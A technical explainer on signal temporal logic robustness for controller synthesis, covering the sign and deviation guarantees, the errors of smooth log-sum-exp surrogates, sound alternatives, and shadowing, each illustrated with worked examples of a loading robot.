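# Why maximizing signal temporal logic robustness need not satisfy the intended requirement

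## What STL robustness is and what a positive value guarantees

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating timed requirements on quantities that vary continuously, such as the position of a robot or the temperature of a room. A formula can require that the robot reach a certain place within ten seconds, or that the temperature stay within a band for an hour. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL to check recorded or simulated behaviour against a written requirement. Engineers now also use it for synthesis, in which a computer searches for control inputs that make the system satisfy a given formula.

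Signal temporal logic (STL) robustness is a score given to each trajectory of a system. The score is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The further the score is from zero, the more it takes to change that result. Designers build many controllers by maximizing this score, but such a controller can score highly and still fail the requirement its designer had in mind, for largely unrelated reasons. Telling these reasons apart requires knowing exactly what the score is and what a positive value guarantees.

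### Formulas and scores

A signal x gives the state of the system at each time t. For a robot on a flat floor, the state might be its position p, two coordinates in metres. A predicate function μ maps a state to a real number, and the matching predicate holds whenever that number is zero or more. "The robot is within 1 m of the point g" is written 1 − |p − g| ≥ 0, where |p − g| is the distance from p to g. Larger formulas combine predicates using "not", "and", "or" and the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until". Robustness, written ρ, is defined by one rule for each way of building a formula.

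| Formula | Holds at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ ≥ 0 | μ(x(t)) ≥ 0 | μ(x(t)) |
| not φ | φ fails at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | min of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds at t | max of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every time from t + a to t + b | min of ρ(φ, t′) over those times t′ |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some time from t + a to t + b | max of ρ(φ, t′) over those times t′ |
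| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ holds from t up to t′ | max over t′ of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the min of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to t′ |

The robustness of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' robustness, since both parts must hold, and the robustness of an "or" is the maximum, since one part is enough. "Always" works like an "and" over time, so it takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" works like an "or", so it takes the maximum. For "until", suppose a robot must keep its arm folded until it has docked. Each possible docking time gets the smaller of two values, how well the robot has docked at that time and how well it kept its arm folded before then. The robustness is the largest result over all possible docking times. (Papers differ on whether the arm must still be folded at the instant of docking.) On a sampled trajectory, the minima and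 maxima are taken over a finite list of samples. In continuous time, they become infima and suprema.

Fainekos and Pappas gave these rules for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009). Their motivating example has two signals and the requirement that a value that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfy the requirement, so they get the same yes-or-no verdict, but a little noise makes one of them fail. Donzé and Maler restated the score for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010) and added a separate measure, temporal robustness, for shifts in time. The definitions have hardly changed since then. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs give essentially the same ones in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*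 (2026).

The size of a positive score is the margin, measured in the units of the predicate functions. For the robot, those units are metres. The predicates in Smith and Leahy (2026), *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, count robots in a region, so the margin there is the number of surplus robots.

### A robot, a loading point and an obstacle

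Suppose a robot must come within 1 m of a loading point g at some time in the next 10 seconds, and must always stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle o. In STL:

eventually[0,10] (1 − |p − g| ≥ 0) and always[0,10] (|p − o| − 0.5 ≥ 0)

With one sample per second there are 11 samples, t = 0, 1, …, 10, and the rules in the table give

ρ = min( max over t of (1 − |p(t) − g|), min over t of (|p(t) − o| − 0.5) ).

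The start is at (0, 0), the loading point at (8, 0.6) and the obstacle at (4, −1.2), all in metres. The robot drives straight ahead at 1 m/s, so p(t) = (t, 0).

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − distance to g | −7.02 | −6.03 | −5.03 | −4.04 | −3.04 | −2.06 | −1.09 | −0.17 | 0.40 | −0.17 | −1.09 |
| distance to o − 0.5 | 3.68 | 2.73 | 1.83 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 1.83 | 2.73 | 3.68 | 4.64 | 5.62 |

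The largest entry in the upper row is 0.40, the smallest in the lower row is 0.70, and the robustness is the smaller of the two, 0.40 m.

No trajectory can score more than 1. Distance is never negative, so 1 − |p − g| is at most 1 at every sample. Its maximum over time is therefore also at most 1, and taking the minimum of that maximum and any other term cannot raise it. To score exactly 1, the robot must be at g at some sample and at least 1.5 m from o at every sample. In this layout, a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s can do this by driving through (4, 0.4) to g and waiting there.

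### The sign and what it settles

A trajectory with positive robustness satisfies the formula, and one with negative robustness violates it. The proof of this sign guarantee works upward from the smallest parts of the formula. For a predicate, the robustness is μ(x(t)) itself, so the claim is immediate. Suppose the claim is true of φ and of ψ. The robustness of "φ and ψ" is the minimum of their scores. If the minimum is positive, both scores are positive, so both formulas hold and so does the "and". If the minimum is negative, at least one score is negative, so that formula fails and the "and" fails with it. The same argument works for "always", with the minimum taken over times instead of over two formulas. "Or" and "eventually" use the maximum, and the argument is the same with minimum and maximum exchanged. "Not" reverses both the sign and the truth value. "Until" combines these steps.

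A score of exactly zero can occur whether or not the formula holds. If the robot passes g at exactly 1 m, the predicate "within 1 m" has value 0 and holds, but its negation also has value 0 and fails. Pant, Abbas and Mangharam therefore call this case inconclusive in *Smooth Operator* (2017). Other papers settle it by convention. Donzé and Maler treat zero as positive, and Varnai and Dimarogonas, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020), define soundness to mean that the score is at least zero if and only if the formula holds.

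That equivalence holds for some formulas. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) derives it for the requirement that a stock price reach a target K at some time and never fall below a floor L, which has the same structure as the robot's formula. If a formula contains a "not", the equivalence can fail when the score is zero. But for every STL formula, a positive score implies satisfaction. A designer needs this property, called soundness, to trust a positive score.

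### How far the trajectory may stray

If a trajectory has robustness r > 0, every trajectory that stays less than r away from it at all times also satisfies the formula. Fainekos and Pappas picture these trajectories as lying inside a tube of radius r around the original.

A positive robustness r guarantees that nearby trajectories also satisfy the formula, provided no predicate function changes faster than the state does, so that |μ(x) − μ(y)| ≤ |x − y| for any two states x and y. Suppose a second trajectory is never more than ε from the first. Each predicate value then differs between them by at most ε. Negation doesn't change the size of the difference. The other operators take minimums and maximums, which change by at most ε when each of their inputs does. The two final scores therefore differ by at most ε. If ε is below r, the second trajectory scores at least r − ε, which is positive,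 so it also satisfies the formula.

The same bound appears in several later papers. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) proves it for the largest pointwise gap between two signals, and *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses it to bound how much a known trajectory error can reduce robustness.

Signed distances meet the condition. The signed distance of a state is its distance to the edge of the region where the predicate holds, positive inside the region and negative outside. Both predicate functions of the loading robot are signed distances, so a 1 cm step changes neither by more than 1 cm. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. If predicate functions can change up to L times as fast as the state, so can the robustness, and a score of r then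 guarantees satisfaction only for deviations smaller than r/L. Donzé and Maler measure the deviation in the predicate values themselves, so their theorem needs no assumption about μ, but its r is no longer a distance that the robot may stray.

For the straight drive past g, the margin of 0.40 m is exact. If the sample at t = 8 moves 0.41 m directly away from g, no sample lies within 1 m of g. In other formulas, the score can understate the real tolerance. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal is 1 away from the nearest bound of each range, so the score is 1, yet it could move by almost 2 in either direction without violating the requirement. This error is on the safe side, and it is why they call the min/max value a robustness estimate.

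The tolerance applies to deviations from the trajectory, not to their causes. *Smooth Operator* summarizes the result as protection against any disturbance smaller than r, which is true only if the disturbance is an offset added to the trajectory. A side wind that carries the robot off course at 0.1 m/s moves it 0.8 m in eight seconds, which is twice the margin.

### Three control problems

Controllers use robustness in three ways. Below, u denotes the control inputs, x the trajectory the system model produces from them, and J a cost such as energy or distance driven.

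- Maximize ρ alone. Smith and Leahy state the general synthesis problem in this form.
- Minimize J subject to ρ ≥ ε, for a chosen threshold ε.
- Minimize J − αρ, a weighted sum in which α > 0 sets the worth of a unit of robustness.

Formulations commonly combine a robustness objective with a robustness constraint. Pant and colleagues maximize robustness minus a weighted cost and can switch a minimum-robustness constraint on or off. Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, minimize a weighted sum and also require the robustness score to be non-negative. With the cost terms at zero, their problem reduces to pure robustness maximization.

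The choice greatly affects the loading robot's behaviour when J is the distance driven in metres. Pure maximization sends the robot to g, with a score of 1. With a threshold of ε = 0, it drives 7.02 m and stops 1 m short of g, with a score of 0 and no margin. A controller that minimizes J under this threshold therefore tends to end up at the awkward case of zero. In the weighted sum, each metre towards g adds 1 to J and α to the weighted robustness term, so if α is below 1 the robot never leaves the start and the optimal score is −7.02. Only the threshold rules out a violation in advance, because the solver returns no plan if it finds none that satisfies the requirement.

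Three families of methods solve these problems. One is mixed-integer programming, which uses yes-or-no variables for the choices inside each maximum, such as which of the 11 samples should be the one near g, and searches the combinations. It finds the global optimum when the dynamics are linear and the predicates are suitably simple, but the search can become very slow. On one benchmark with two targets, Han and colleagues measured 0.39 s for 25 time steps and 470 s for 50, and at 75 steps the solver hit the 600 s limit.

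Gradient methods replace min and max with differentiable approximations and improve a starting guess until no small change helps. On a reach-and-avoid task with 20 time steps, much like the loading robot's, Pant and colleagues' method took 0.31 s on average when it could stop as soon as the formula held, and 3.30 s when it had to maximize robustness.

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs no model of the system. It runs a control policy many times and adjusts it to increase the reward, which here is robustness. Because robustness depends on the whole past of a trajectory, the learner needs some form of memory. Earlier methods append previously visited states to the current one. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, instead keep a compact record of which parts of the formula are still pending and for how long, and derive a different reward from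 that record.

The maximum robustness need not be positive, because the formula may be infeasible. If the loading robot is limited to 0.5 m/s, it can cover only 5 of the 8.02 m to g in the time allowed, so its highest possible robustness is −2.02. Tumova and colleagues regard maximization as particularly useful in such cases, since it finds the plan that violates the formula least.

The solver may also stop too early. In a nonlinear navigation task, Han and colleagues started two gradient-based formulations from 100 random guesses each. One found no solution from 19 of the guesses and the other from 14, although the task was feasible and the best trajectories scored about 0.8. The constraint ρ ≥ 0 in their problem exposed these failures. Under pure maximization, a solver stuck at a poor local optimum can return a plan with a negative score, so someone has to check the sign.

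### From the score to the intended requirement

When the optimizer returns a positive score, the designer gets what they wanted only if several conditions hold. If the optimizer used a smooth surrogate, the surrogate score must reflect the true score of the sampled plan. The sampled plan must be close enough to the real trajectory, which runs through continuous time and is subject to disturbances, model error and delay. The real trajectory must satisfy the formula, and the formula must express the intended requirement, meaning what the designer wants of the real system.

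If a plan's true score is positive, the sign guarantee ensures that the plan satisfies the formula, and the deviation guarantee extends this to trajectories within the plan's margin. Neither ensures that the true score is positive or that satisfying the formula meets the intended requirement. For example, the straight drive from (0, 0) has a true score of 0.40 and satisfies its formula, but it takes the robot past the loading point at full speed. After ten seconds the robot is 2 m beyond that point, still moving and without a load.

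## Smoothing errors that turn a violation into a positive score

The sign guarantee holds for the exact robustness score, but gradient methods usually maximize a smooth surrogate. The surrogate can be positive when the exact score is negative, so a designer who looks only at the surrogate can mistake a violation for a success.

### Why gradient methods replace min and max

A gradient method changes the control inputs in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor that widens ahead, and its score is its distance to the nearer wall. Driving forward would increase its distance to both walls. But the gradient of the minimum depends only on the smaller distance, so it points away from the nearer wall, mostly sideways. The next step takes the robot across the midline, where the other wall is nearer and the gradient points back. On the midline,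 the two distances are equal and the minimum has no gradient. The solver can zigzag across the midline or stop there, although better positions lie ahead.

Pant and colleagues measured the effect by running the same gradient-based solver on the exact score and on a smooth surrogate. In one task, a heating system had to keep a room between 22 and 28 °C from hour 10 to hour 19, so the best possible score was 3. Over 100 random starting states, plans from the surrogate averaged a robustness of 2.99, while those from the exact score averaged −0.15. In a second task with two quadrotors, both versions satisfied the formula from all three starting trajectories, but the exact version stopped at 0.18 each time and the smooth one reached 0.37. Pant and colleagues conjecture that the solver stalled at points where the exact score has no gradient.

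### The log-sum-exp approximation

Their surrogate uses the log-sum-exp function. For m numbers a₁, …, aₘ, the smooth maximum is

smax(a₁, …, aₘ) = (1/β) ln(e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ)),

where β > 0 sets the sharpness. (Many papers write k or κ for β.) Exponentials magnify differences, so the largest entry dominates the sum. Call that entry M. The sum contains e^(βM), and none of its m terms is larger, so it lies between e^(βM) and m·e^(βM). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

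M ≤ smax ≤ M + ln(m)/β.

The smooth minimum is smin(a₁, …, aₘ) = −smax(−a₁, …, −aₘ). By the same argument, it lies between the true minimum minus ln(m)/β and the true minimum. This smoothing therefore never underestimates a maximum or overestimates a minimum.

Both errors are largest when all entries are equal. If n entries tie for the maximum M, the sum contains n copies of e^(βM), so the error is at least ln(n)/β. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) uses this bound to study sign errors. The gradient gives every entry a positive weight proportional to e^(βaᵢ). These weights change gradually with the entries, which removes the jumps in the gradient of the exact score.

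### Waiting just outside the loading zone

Suppose the loading robot has no obstacle to avoid and starts 6.1 m from g. It drives towards g at 1 m/s for five seconds, then waits 1.1 m from g, 0.1 m short of the loading zone. With one sample per second, the predicate function 1 − |p − g| is −0.1 at the six samples from t = 5 to t = 10 and at most −1.1 before then. The robot never enters the zone, and the exact robustness of "eventually" is −0.1.

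With β = 10, the five earlier samples add almost nothing to the sum, and the surrogate is

−0.1 + ln(6)/10 = +0.08.

The surrogate is positive even though all six samples narrowly miss the zone. Three samples would have been enough, since ln(3)/10 is 0.11. In general, n equal samples at −δ produce a positive surrogate when n exceeds e^(βδ). Faster sampling makes the error larger. At ten samples per second, the same five-second wait produces 51 samples, and the robot could stand 0.39 m outside the zone without getting a negative score.

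Whether an optimizer returns such a plan depends on the control problem. Under pure maximization, moving closer to g raises the surrogate, so the robot enters the zone if it can. If a locked gate keeps it out, the best available plan still gets a positive surrogate, so the designer doesn't learn that the task is infeasible. If the solver instead minimizes the distance driven, subject to a surrogate of at least zero, the shortest allowed plan stops about 0.18 m outside the zone because of the smoothing error.

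"Until" formulas produce ties even when the robot doesn't wait. Suppose the robot with the folding arm must dock between 5 and 10 seconds from now, and the arm opens too far at t = 2, with a predicate value of −0.1. This lapse comes before every possible docking time, so if the robot is docked at all six samples from t = 5 to t = 10, each one scores exactly −0.1, and the smooth maximum over them is again about +0.08. *SparseMax-dSTL* gives a general lower bound on the surrogate, which is −δ − e + ln(n)/β when n docking times tie at −δ and the smooth minimums inside them understate the true minimums by at most e.

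### Satisfying plans with negative scores

The smooth minimum errs in the opposite direction. If the robot must always stay 0.5 m from an obstacle and stays exactly 0.6 m away at all 11 samples, its clearance margin is +0.1. At β = 10 the surrogate is

0.1 − ln(11)/10 = −0.14.

A solver that requires a non-negative surrogate rejects this plan, although the plan satisfies the formula. A robot that keeps a constant distance would need 0.24 m of extra clearance to pass.

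Errors of this kind can dominate in practice. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, planned paths for a simulated robot in four environments, with 50 random starts in each. With log-sum-exp at β = 3 in the first environment, the final plans averaged −0.739 on the surrogate but +0.182 on the exact score. At β = 1, where smoothing is stronger, the plans themselves were worse, with an average exact score of −1.213, compared with +0.416 at β = 9. Strong smoothing therefore led the solver to bad plans as well as giving inaccurate scores to good ones.

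### How errors combine in nested formulas

In a nested formula, the inner approximations become inputs to the outer ones. Welikala and colleagues track the total error with intervals. Here the error is the exact score minus the surrogate, so a negative error means the surrogate is too high. For log-sum-exp, a maximum over m entries contributes an error between −ln(m)/β and 0, and a minimum contributes one between 0 and ln(m)/β.

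Now suppose the entries already carry errors, each with a known lower and upper limit. An exact minimum or maximum of these entries has an error no lower than the smallest of the lower limits and no higher than the largest of the upper limits. The smooth operator then adds its own interval. Repeating this from the predicates upward gives an interval for the whole formula. For the loading robot's full formula, "eventually within 1 m of g and always at least 0.5 m from o", with 11 samples and β = 10, the steps are:

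| Part of the formula | Exact score minus surrogate |
|---|---|
| eventually near g | −0.24 to 0 |
| always clear of o | 0 to 0.24 |
| both, joined by "and" | −0.24 to 0.31 |

The last upper limit is 0.24 plus ln(2)/10, or about 0.31, where ln(2)/10 is the error of a smooth minimum over two entries. The plan therefore satisfies the formula if the surrogate is above 0.24 and violates it if the surrogate is below −0.31. Between those values, the sign of the true robustness is uncertain.

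Each further level widens the interval. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) cites a theorem by Damera and colleagues that bounds the total error for surrogates that never overstate the exact score. If the formula is drawn as a tree with the predicate values as leaves, the bound is the largest sum of maximum possible errors along any path from the top to a leaf.

### A surrogate that errs only downwards

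Since only the smooth maximum overstates, replacing it is enough to restore soundness. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, keep the log-sum-exp minimum and use a weighted average as the maximum:

smax(a₁, …, aₘ) = (a₁e^(βa₁) + … + aₘe^(βaₘ)) / (e^(βa₁) + … + e^(βaₘ)).

A weighted average can't exceed its largest entry. For the robot waiting outside the zone it is −0.10, however long the robot waits.

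The proof of soundness starts with the predicates, whose values are exact, and works upward through the formula. If each part's surrogate is no higher than its exact score, the maximum of the surrogates is no higher than the maximum of the exact scores, and the weighted average of the surrogates is no higher than their maximum. The same reasoning covers the minimum. A positive surrogate therefore implies a positive exact score for any β. Negating an underestimate produces an overestimate, so Gilpin and colleagues first rewrite the formula to apply "not" only to predicates.

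Subtracting the largest possible error from the log-sum-exp maximum also restores soundness. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* uses this version as a baseline, and *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) subtracts ln(2)/β for an "or" of two parts. The amount subtracted is the same whether or not the entries tie. In the straight drive past g from (0, 0), one sample is clearly the best and the exact score of "eventually" is 0.40. At β = 10, the weighted average is also 0.40 to two decimals, but the shifted log-sum-exp is 0.16.

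The weighted average does badly when β is small and many samples are far from the goal. At β = 1, the same drive gets −0.24, because the early samples, up to 8 m from g, pull the average down. The average also has a negative gradient for any entry more than 1/β below it, so a small increase in that entry lowers the average. The entry's added weight pulls the average down more than its added value raises it. At β = 10, bringing the robot slightly closer to g at t = 7 makes the surrogate slightly worse, which cannot happen with the exact maximum.

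The main drawback of soundness is a smaller feasible set. Plans with a small positive margin can have a negative surrogate, so a solver that requires a non-negative surrogate excludes them. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to pass through a narrow tunnel. They found a path with β = 10, and explain that an overly conservative surrogate would have kept the solver from finding it. In an easier layout with β = 2, conservatism was useful because the robot reached its targets early and stayed in them longer.

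The experimental evidence for the sound surrogate is mixed. In a test with random starting positions, Gilpin and colleagues obtained an average exact score of 0.174 with their sound surrogate and −0.120 with log-sum-exp. Welikala and colleagues compared the same two surrogates in their fourth environment at β = 3, where the sound one did far worse, with an average exact score of −1.345 against 0.410. Its average surrogate value was also negative, at −1.729, so the failure was visible. Soundness prevents a violation from receiving a positive score, but it doesn't help the solver find a trajectory that satisfies the requirement.

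### Optimizing the exact score with smooth constraints

Raising β shrinks the error of the sound surrogate, but Han and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that no finite β removes it in general. For the weighted average, the error is the sum of each entry's distance below the maximum M, multiplied by its weight. Entries tied at M contribute nothing. If the next highest value is d below M, every other entry contributes at least d times its weight, so the error is at least d times their combined weight. That is positive unless all entries are equal. For the smooth minimum, let s be the number of entries tied at the minimum. The error is

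(1/β) ln(s + the sum of e^(−β(aᵢ − min)) over the other entries).

With two or more entries, the expression inside the logarithm always exceeds 1, so the error is always positive.

Their alternative keeps the exact score and adds variables. To require that a minimum be at least r, it is enough to require that every entry be at least r, and each of those constraints is smooth. For a maximum, the solver also chooses weights λ₁, …, λₘ, which must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the constraint is

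λ₁a₁ + … + λₘaₘ ≥ r.

Some choice of weights meets the constraint exactly when the true maximum is at least r, because the solver can put all the weight on the largest entry and no weighted average can exceed that entry. Gilpin and colleagues' formula also takes a weighted average, but it fixes the weights in advance, which causes its error.

Applying these rules throughout the formula gives a smooth problem with the same feasible trajectories and the same best possible value as the original. The number of added variables and constraints grows in proportion to the size of the formula's tree. For the robot waiting outside the zone, all 11 entries are at most −0.1, so no weights can produce a positive score.

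Han and colleagues tested both methods on four planning tasks with linear dynamics. For plans of 25 time steps, they started each method from the global optimum found by a mixed-integer solver. The exact method stayed there, but the sound surrogate moved to a worse plan in every task. Lower values in the table are better.

| Task, 25 steps | Global optimum | Exact reformulation | Sound surrogate |
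|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets | 3.94 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| Many targets | 6.94 | 6.94 | 7.08 |
| Narrow passage | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.89 |
| Door puzzle | 27.69 | 27.69 | 30.10 |

The added variables can greatly increase solving time. With 50 steps, the exact method took 569 s to solve the door puzzle and the surrogate took 9.6 s. With 75 steps, the exact method reached the 600 s limit, while the surrogate took 47.5 s. In the nonlinear navigation task, the exact method failed slightly more often than the surrogate. The best trajectories had an exact robustness of 0.80 with the exact method and 0.79 with the surrogate at β = 25, so the surrogate reduced the safety margin only slightly.

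The method guarantees that any plan meeting all the constraints satisfies the formula. However, the reformulation doesn't make the problem convex. Han and colleagues state that a numerical solver may miss the global optimum, even though the reformulated problem's global optimum is correct.

### Why no smooth operator keeps everything

The reformulation needs extra variables because no single formula for "and" can have all the properties a designer would like. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that three of these properties cannot all hold at once. Let A(a, b) be the score of an "and" whose parts score a and b.

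- A is sound in their sense, so A(a, b) ≥ 0 if and only if both a and b are at least 0.
- A is idempotent, meaning that A(a, a) = a. Requiring the same thing twice doesn't change the score.
- A is smooth, so it has a continuous gradient everywhere.

Suppose A has all three properties, and fix b > 0. By soundness, A(a, b) is negative when a < 0 and at least 0 when a = 0. Since A is continuous, A(0, b) must be 0. This holds for every b > 0, so A does not change as b increases from 0 with a held at 0, and its slope in the b direction at (0, 0) is 0. The same argument with a and b exchanged shows that the slope in the a direction is also 0.

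If both parts rise from 0 to a small number h, a smooth function with zero slope in both directions changes by much less than h. But idempotence requires A(h, h) = h, so no such A exists.

Every conjunction operator gives up at least one of the properties:

| Operator for "and" | Sound (if and only if) | Idempotent | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | yes | yes | no |
| Log-sum-exp minimum | no | no | yes |
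| Weighted-average minimum | no | yes | yes |
| D-GMSR | yes | no | yes |

A positive log-sum-exp minimum still implies that all parts hold, but the converse can fail. The weighted-average minimum, which Welikala and colleagues include in two of their surrogates, gives the smallest entries the most weight but can still be positive when a part is violated. For example, at β = 1, parts scoring −0.01 and 1 receive a combined score of +0.26.

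The measure in the last row comes from Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, who designed it partly to counter shadowing, the insensitivity of a min/max score to all but one instant. They prove that D-GMSR is smooth and that its sign always agrees with the exact score. By the impossibility result, it can't be idempotent, and its formula confirms this. With equal weights and n positive parts, the score of an "and" is

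√((εⁿ + a₁²·…·aₙ²)^(1/n)) − √ε,

where ε is a small positive constant. If all parts equal a, the result is always less than a. For ε = 10⁻⁸, the value Uzun and colleagues use in their examples, the shortfall is at most 0.0001.

So small a shortfall hardly matters in itself, but the proof also shows that any smooth and sound "and" must be flat at the point where all its parts are zero, which is on the boundary between violation and satisfaction. A gradient method has little to follow in a flat region. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a simplified form of D-GMSR and notes that a larger smoothing constant makes the function flatter near zero.

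The sign of a D-GMSR score is reliable, but its size no longer bounds how far the robot can deviate without violating the requirement. When every part of the requirement has a positive score, D-GMSR is nearly the geometric mean of those scores. If a robot has 0.1 m of clearance from one obstacle and 10 m from another, D-GMSR scores the plan at about 1.0, although a deviation of just over 0.1 m could cause a collision.

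### Checking and tightening the surrogate

The simplest safeguard is to compute the exact robustness of the finished plan. This takes one pass through the formula with ordinary minimums and maximums, and it catches every false success that smoothing causes in the sampled plan. *ScanSTL* (2026), a tool for computing robustness quickly, provides its smooth functions separately from its exact evaluator. Pant and colleagues report a smoothed score of 0.411 and an exact score of 0.369 for their quadrotors. Both are positive, so the overstatement did no harm there, but an error of that size would hide a violation of up to 0.04.

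With this check, even a surrogate that overstates robustness can lead the solver to good plans. Welikala and colleagues tested one that never understates exact robustness. At β = 3, it led to the highest average exact robustness of their four surrogates in all four environments. In the first environment, its value was 0.698 for plans whose exact robustness averaged 0.401. The check cannot recover good plans that the solver discarded, and if the exact robustness is negative, the designer has to start again with different settings or a different initial guess.

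A stricter approach requires the surrogate value to exceed the error bound during optimization. Pant and colleagues' optional minimum-robustness constraint can enforce this, though they left it off in their case studies. Their faster mode stops once the surrogate is high enough to guarantee a non-negative exact score. Welikala and colleagues derive a similar stopping rule from their error intervals. For the loading robot's full formula at β = 10, the threshold is 0.24. This excludes the plan that waits outside the zone, but it can also exclude good plans, because the surrogate may understate the exact score by up to 0.31. Only plans with an exact score of at least 0.55 are certain to pass.

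Raising β lowers the threshold but again makes the gradient depend almost entirely on one sample. To reduce the error of a maximum over 11 samples to 1 cm, β must be about 240, and an entry 0.1 m below the maximum then has e^(−24) times the weight of the largest. Large exponents can also overflow floating-point arithmetic. Subtracting the largest entry before taking exponentials prevents this, but other numerical limits remain. *ScanSTL* fills unused positions with large finite numbers, and its guarantees can fail for extreme predicate values or extreme β.

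A compromise is to start with a small β, which gives broad gradients, and raise it in stages as the plan improves. Uzun and colleagues suggest this as a possible remedy but warn that it adds decision variables and may undermine the solver's convergence guarantees. Welikala and colleagues adjusted β every 25 iterations in one demonstration. They also tried a related two-stage method that used the plan from the overstating surrogate as the starting point for log-sum-exp. Average exact robustness rose by 46% in one environment and by less than 2% in the other three. Because β is still finite at the last stage, the final plan also needs an exact robustness check.

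## Scores decided by a single moment

Checking a plan with exact robustness removes the smoothing error, but the exact score is still the value of one predicate at one instant, possibly with its sign reversed. This is because a minimum or maximum returns one of its inputs, and "not" only changes the sign. For the loading robot, the two predicates produce 22 values over 11 samples, and the robustness equals one of them. The instant and predicate that supply this value are the critical time point.

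In the straight drive past g from (0, 0), the critical time point is t = 8, where "within 1 m of g" has the value 0.40. Small changes to the other 21 values leave the score at 0.40. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this "shadowing". Uzun and colleagues call dependence on one instant "locality" and dependence on one part of the formula "masking".

### Two robots with the same score

Suppose the loading robot can drive at 2 m/s. A prompt robot drives straight to (8, 0), arrives at t = 4 and stays there. A late robot waits at the start for five seconds, then drives along the same line and passes (8, 0) at t = 9 without slowing down. The table shows 1 − |p − g| for both.

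| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt robot | −7.02 | −5.03 | −3.04 | −1.09 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Late robot | −7.02 | −7.02 | −7.02 | −7.02 | −7.02 | −7.02 | −5.03 | −3.04 | −1.09 | 0.40 | −1.09 |

Both robots pass the obstacle with a clearance margin of 0.70, so both have a robustness of 0.40. The prompt robot is in the loading zone at seven samples, but the late robot is there at only one. If a gust pushes the late robot 0.41 m directly away from g at t = 9, it violates the formula. The prompt robot would still satisfy the formula after the same gust at any single sample, because it would still be in the zone at six or more samples. The shared score of 0.40 is the deviation that both robots can tolerate even if it occurs at every sample.

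A momentary touch thus scores as high under "eventually" as a long stay, while the score for "always" depends only on the worst instant. Either robot could come 0.3 m closer to the obstacle, at one sample or at many, and still score 0.40. Maximizing robustness does not favor any of these trajectories over the others.

In two published examples, optimizers maximized robustness with only brief visits to the required regions. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) describes a route that had to visit two regions in successive time windows and avoid an obstacle. A mixed-integer solver found two different trajectories that reached the maximum score of 1, and both visited each region at a single time step. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi,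 Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that had to visit each of two bands of values at least once every four steps. The controller that maximized ordinary robustness met this requirement, but it passed through the bands without staying and overshot them three times.

If the robot needs time to load, the designer can include a minimum stay in the formula. "Eventually[0,8] always[0,2] within 1 m of g" requires three consecutive samples in the zone. The prompt robot still scores 0.40, but the late robot now scores −1.09. The designer has to choose the minimum stay, and staying longer does not raise the score.

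### Stalling at a negative score

Shadowing also makes it harder to find a satisfying trajectory. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with one loading point 4 m to its right and another 5 m to its left. It may use either, but a locked gate blocks the corridor 2 m to its right. At the start, the right point scores −3 and the left point scores −4. The maximum depends only on the better score, so a gradient method sends the robot right until it reaches the gate, where the score is −1.

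To score above −1, the robot must come within 2 m of the left-hand point, which means driving 3 m to the left of its starting position. Driving a shorter distance left does not raise the score, so the solver stalls at −1, although the robot could easily satisfy the formula by going left.

Uzun and colleagues maximized a smoothed minimum and a smoothed maximum of five values, each with a sharpness of 25. With the minimum, only the lowest value rose noticeably until another became the lowest, and all five were positive after many iterations. With the maximum, only the value that started highest rose. Optimizing "always", which takes a minimum over time, is therefore slow but improves every sample. Optimizing "eventually", which takes a maximum, improves only the sample that was closest to the goal in the initial guess, even if the robot can never reach the goal at that time.

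Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty with "and", whose score is the minimum of its parts' scores. If two parts both score −1, improving only one leaves the minimum at −1. A learner that tries random changes therefore gets a higher reward only when a change improves both parts at once. To avoid this, Varnai and Dimarogonas want a score with the shadow-lifting property, which means that when all parts have the same non-zero value, raising any one of them must raise the score.

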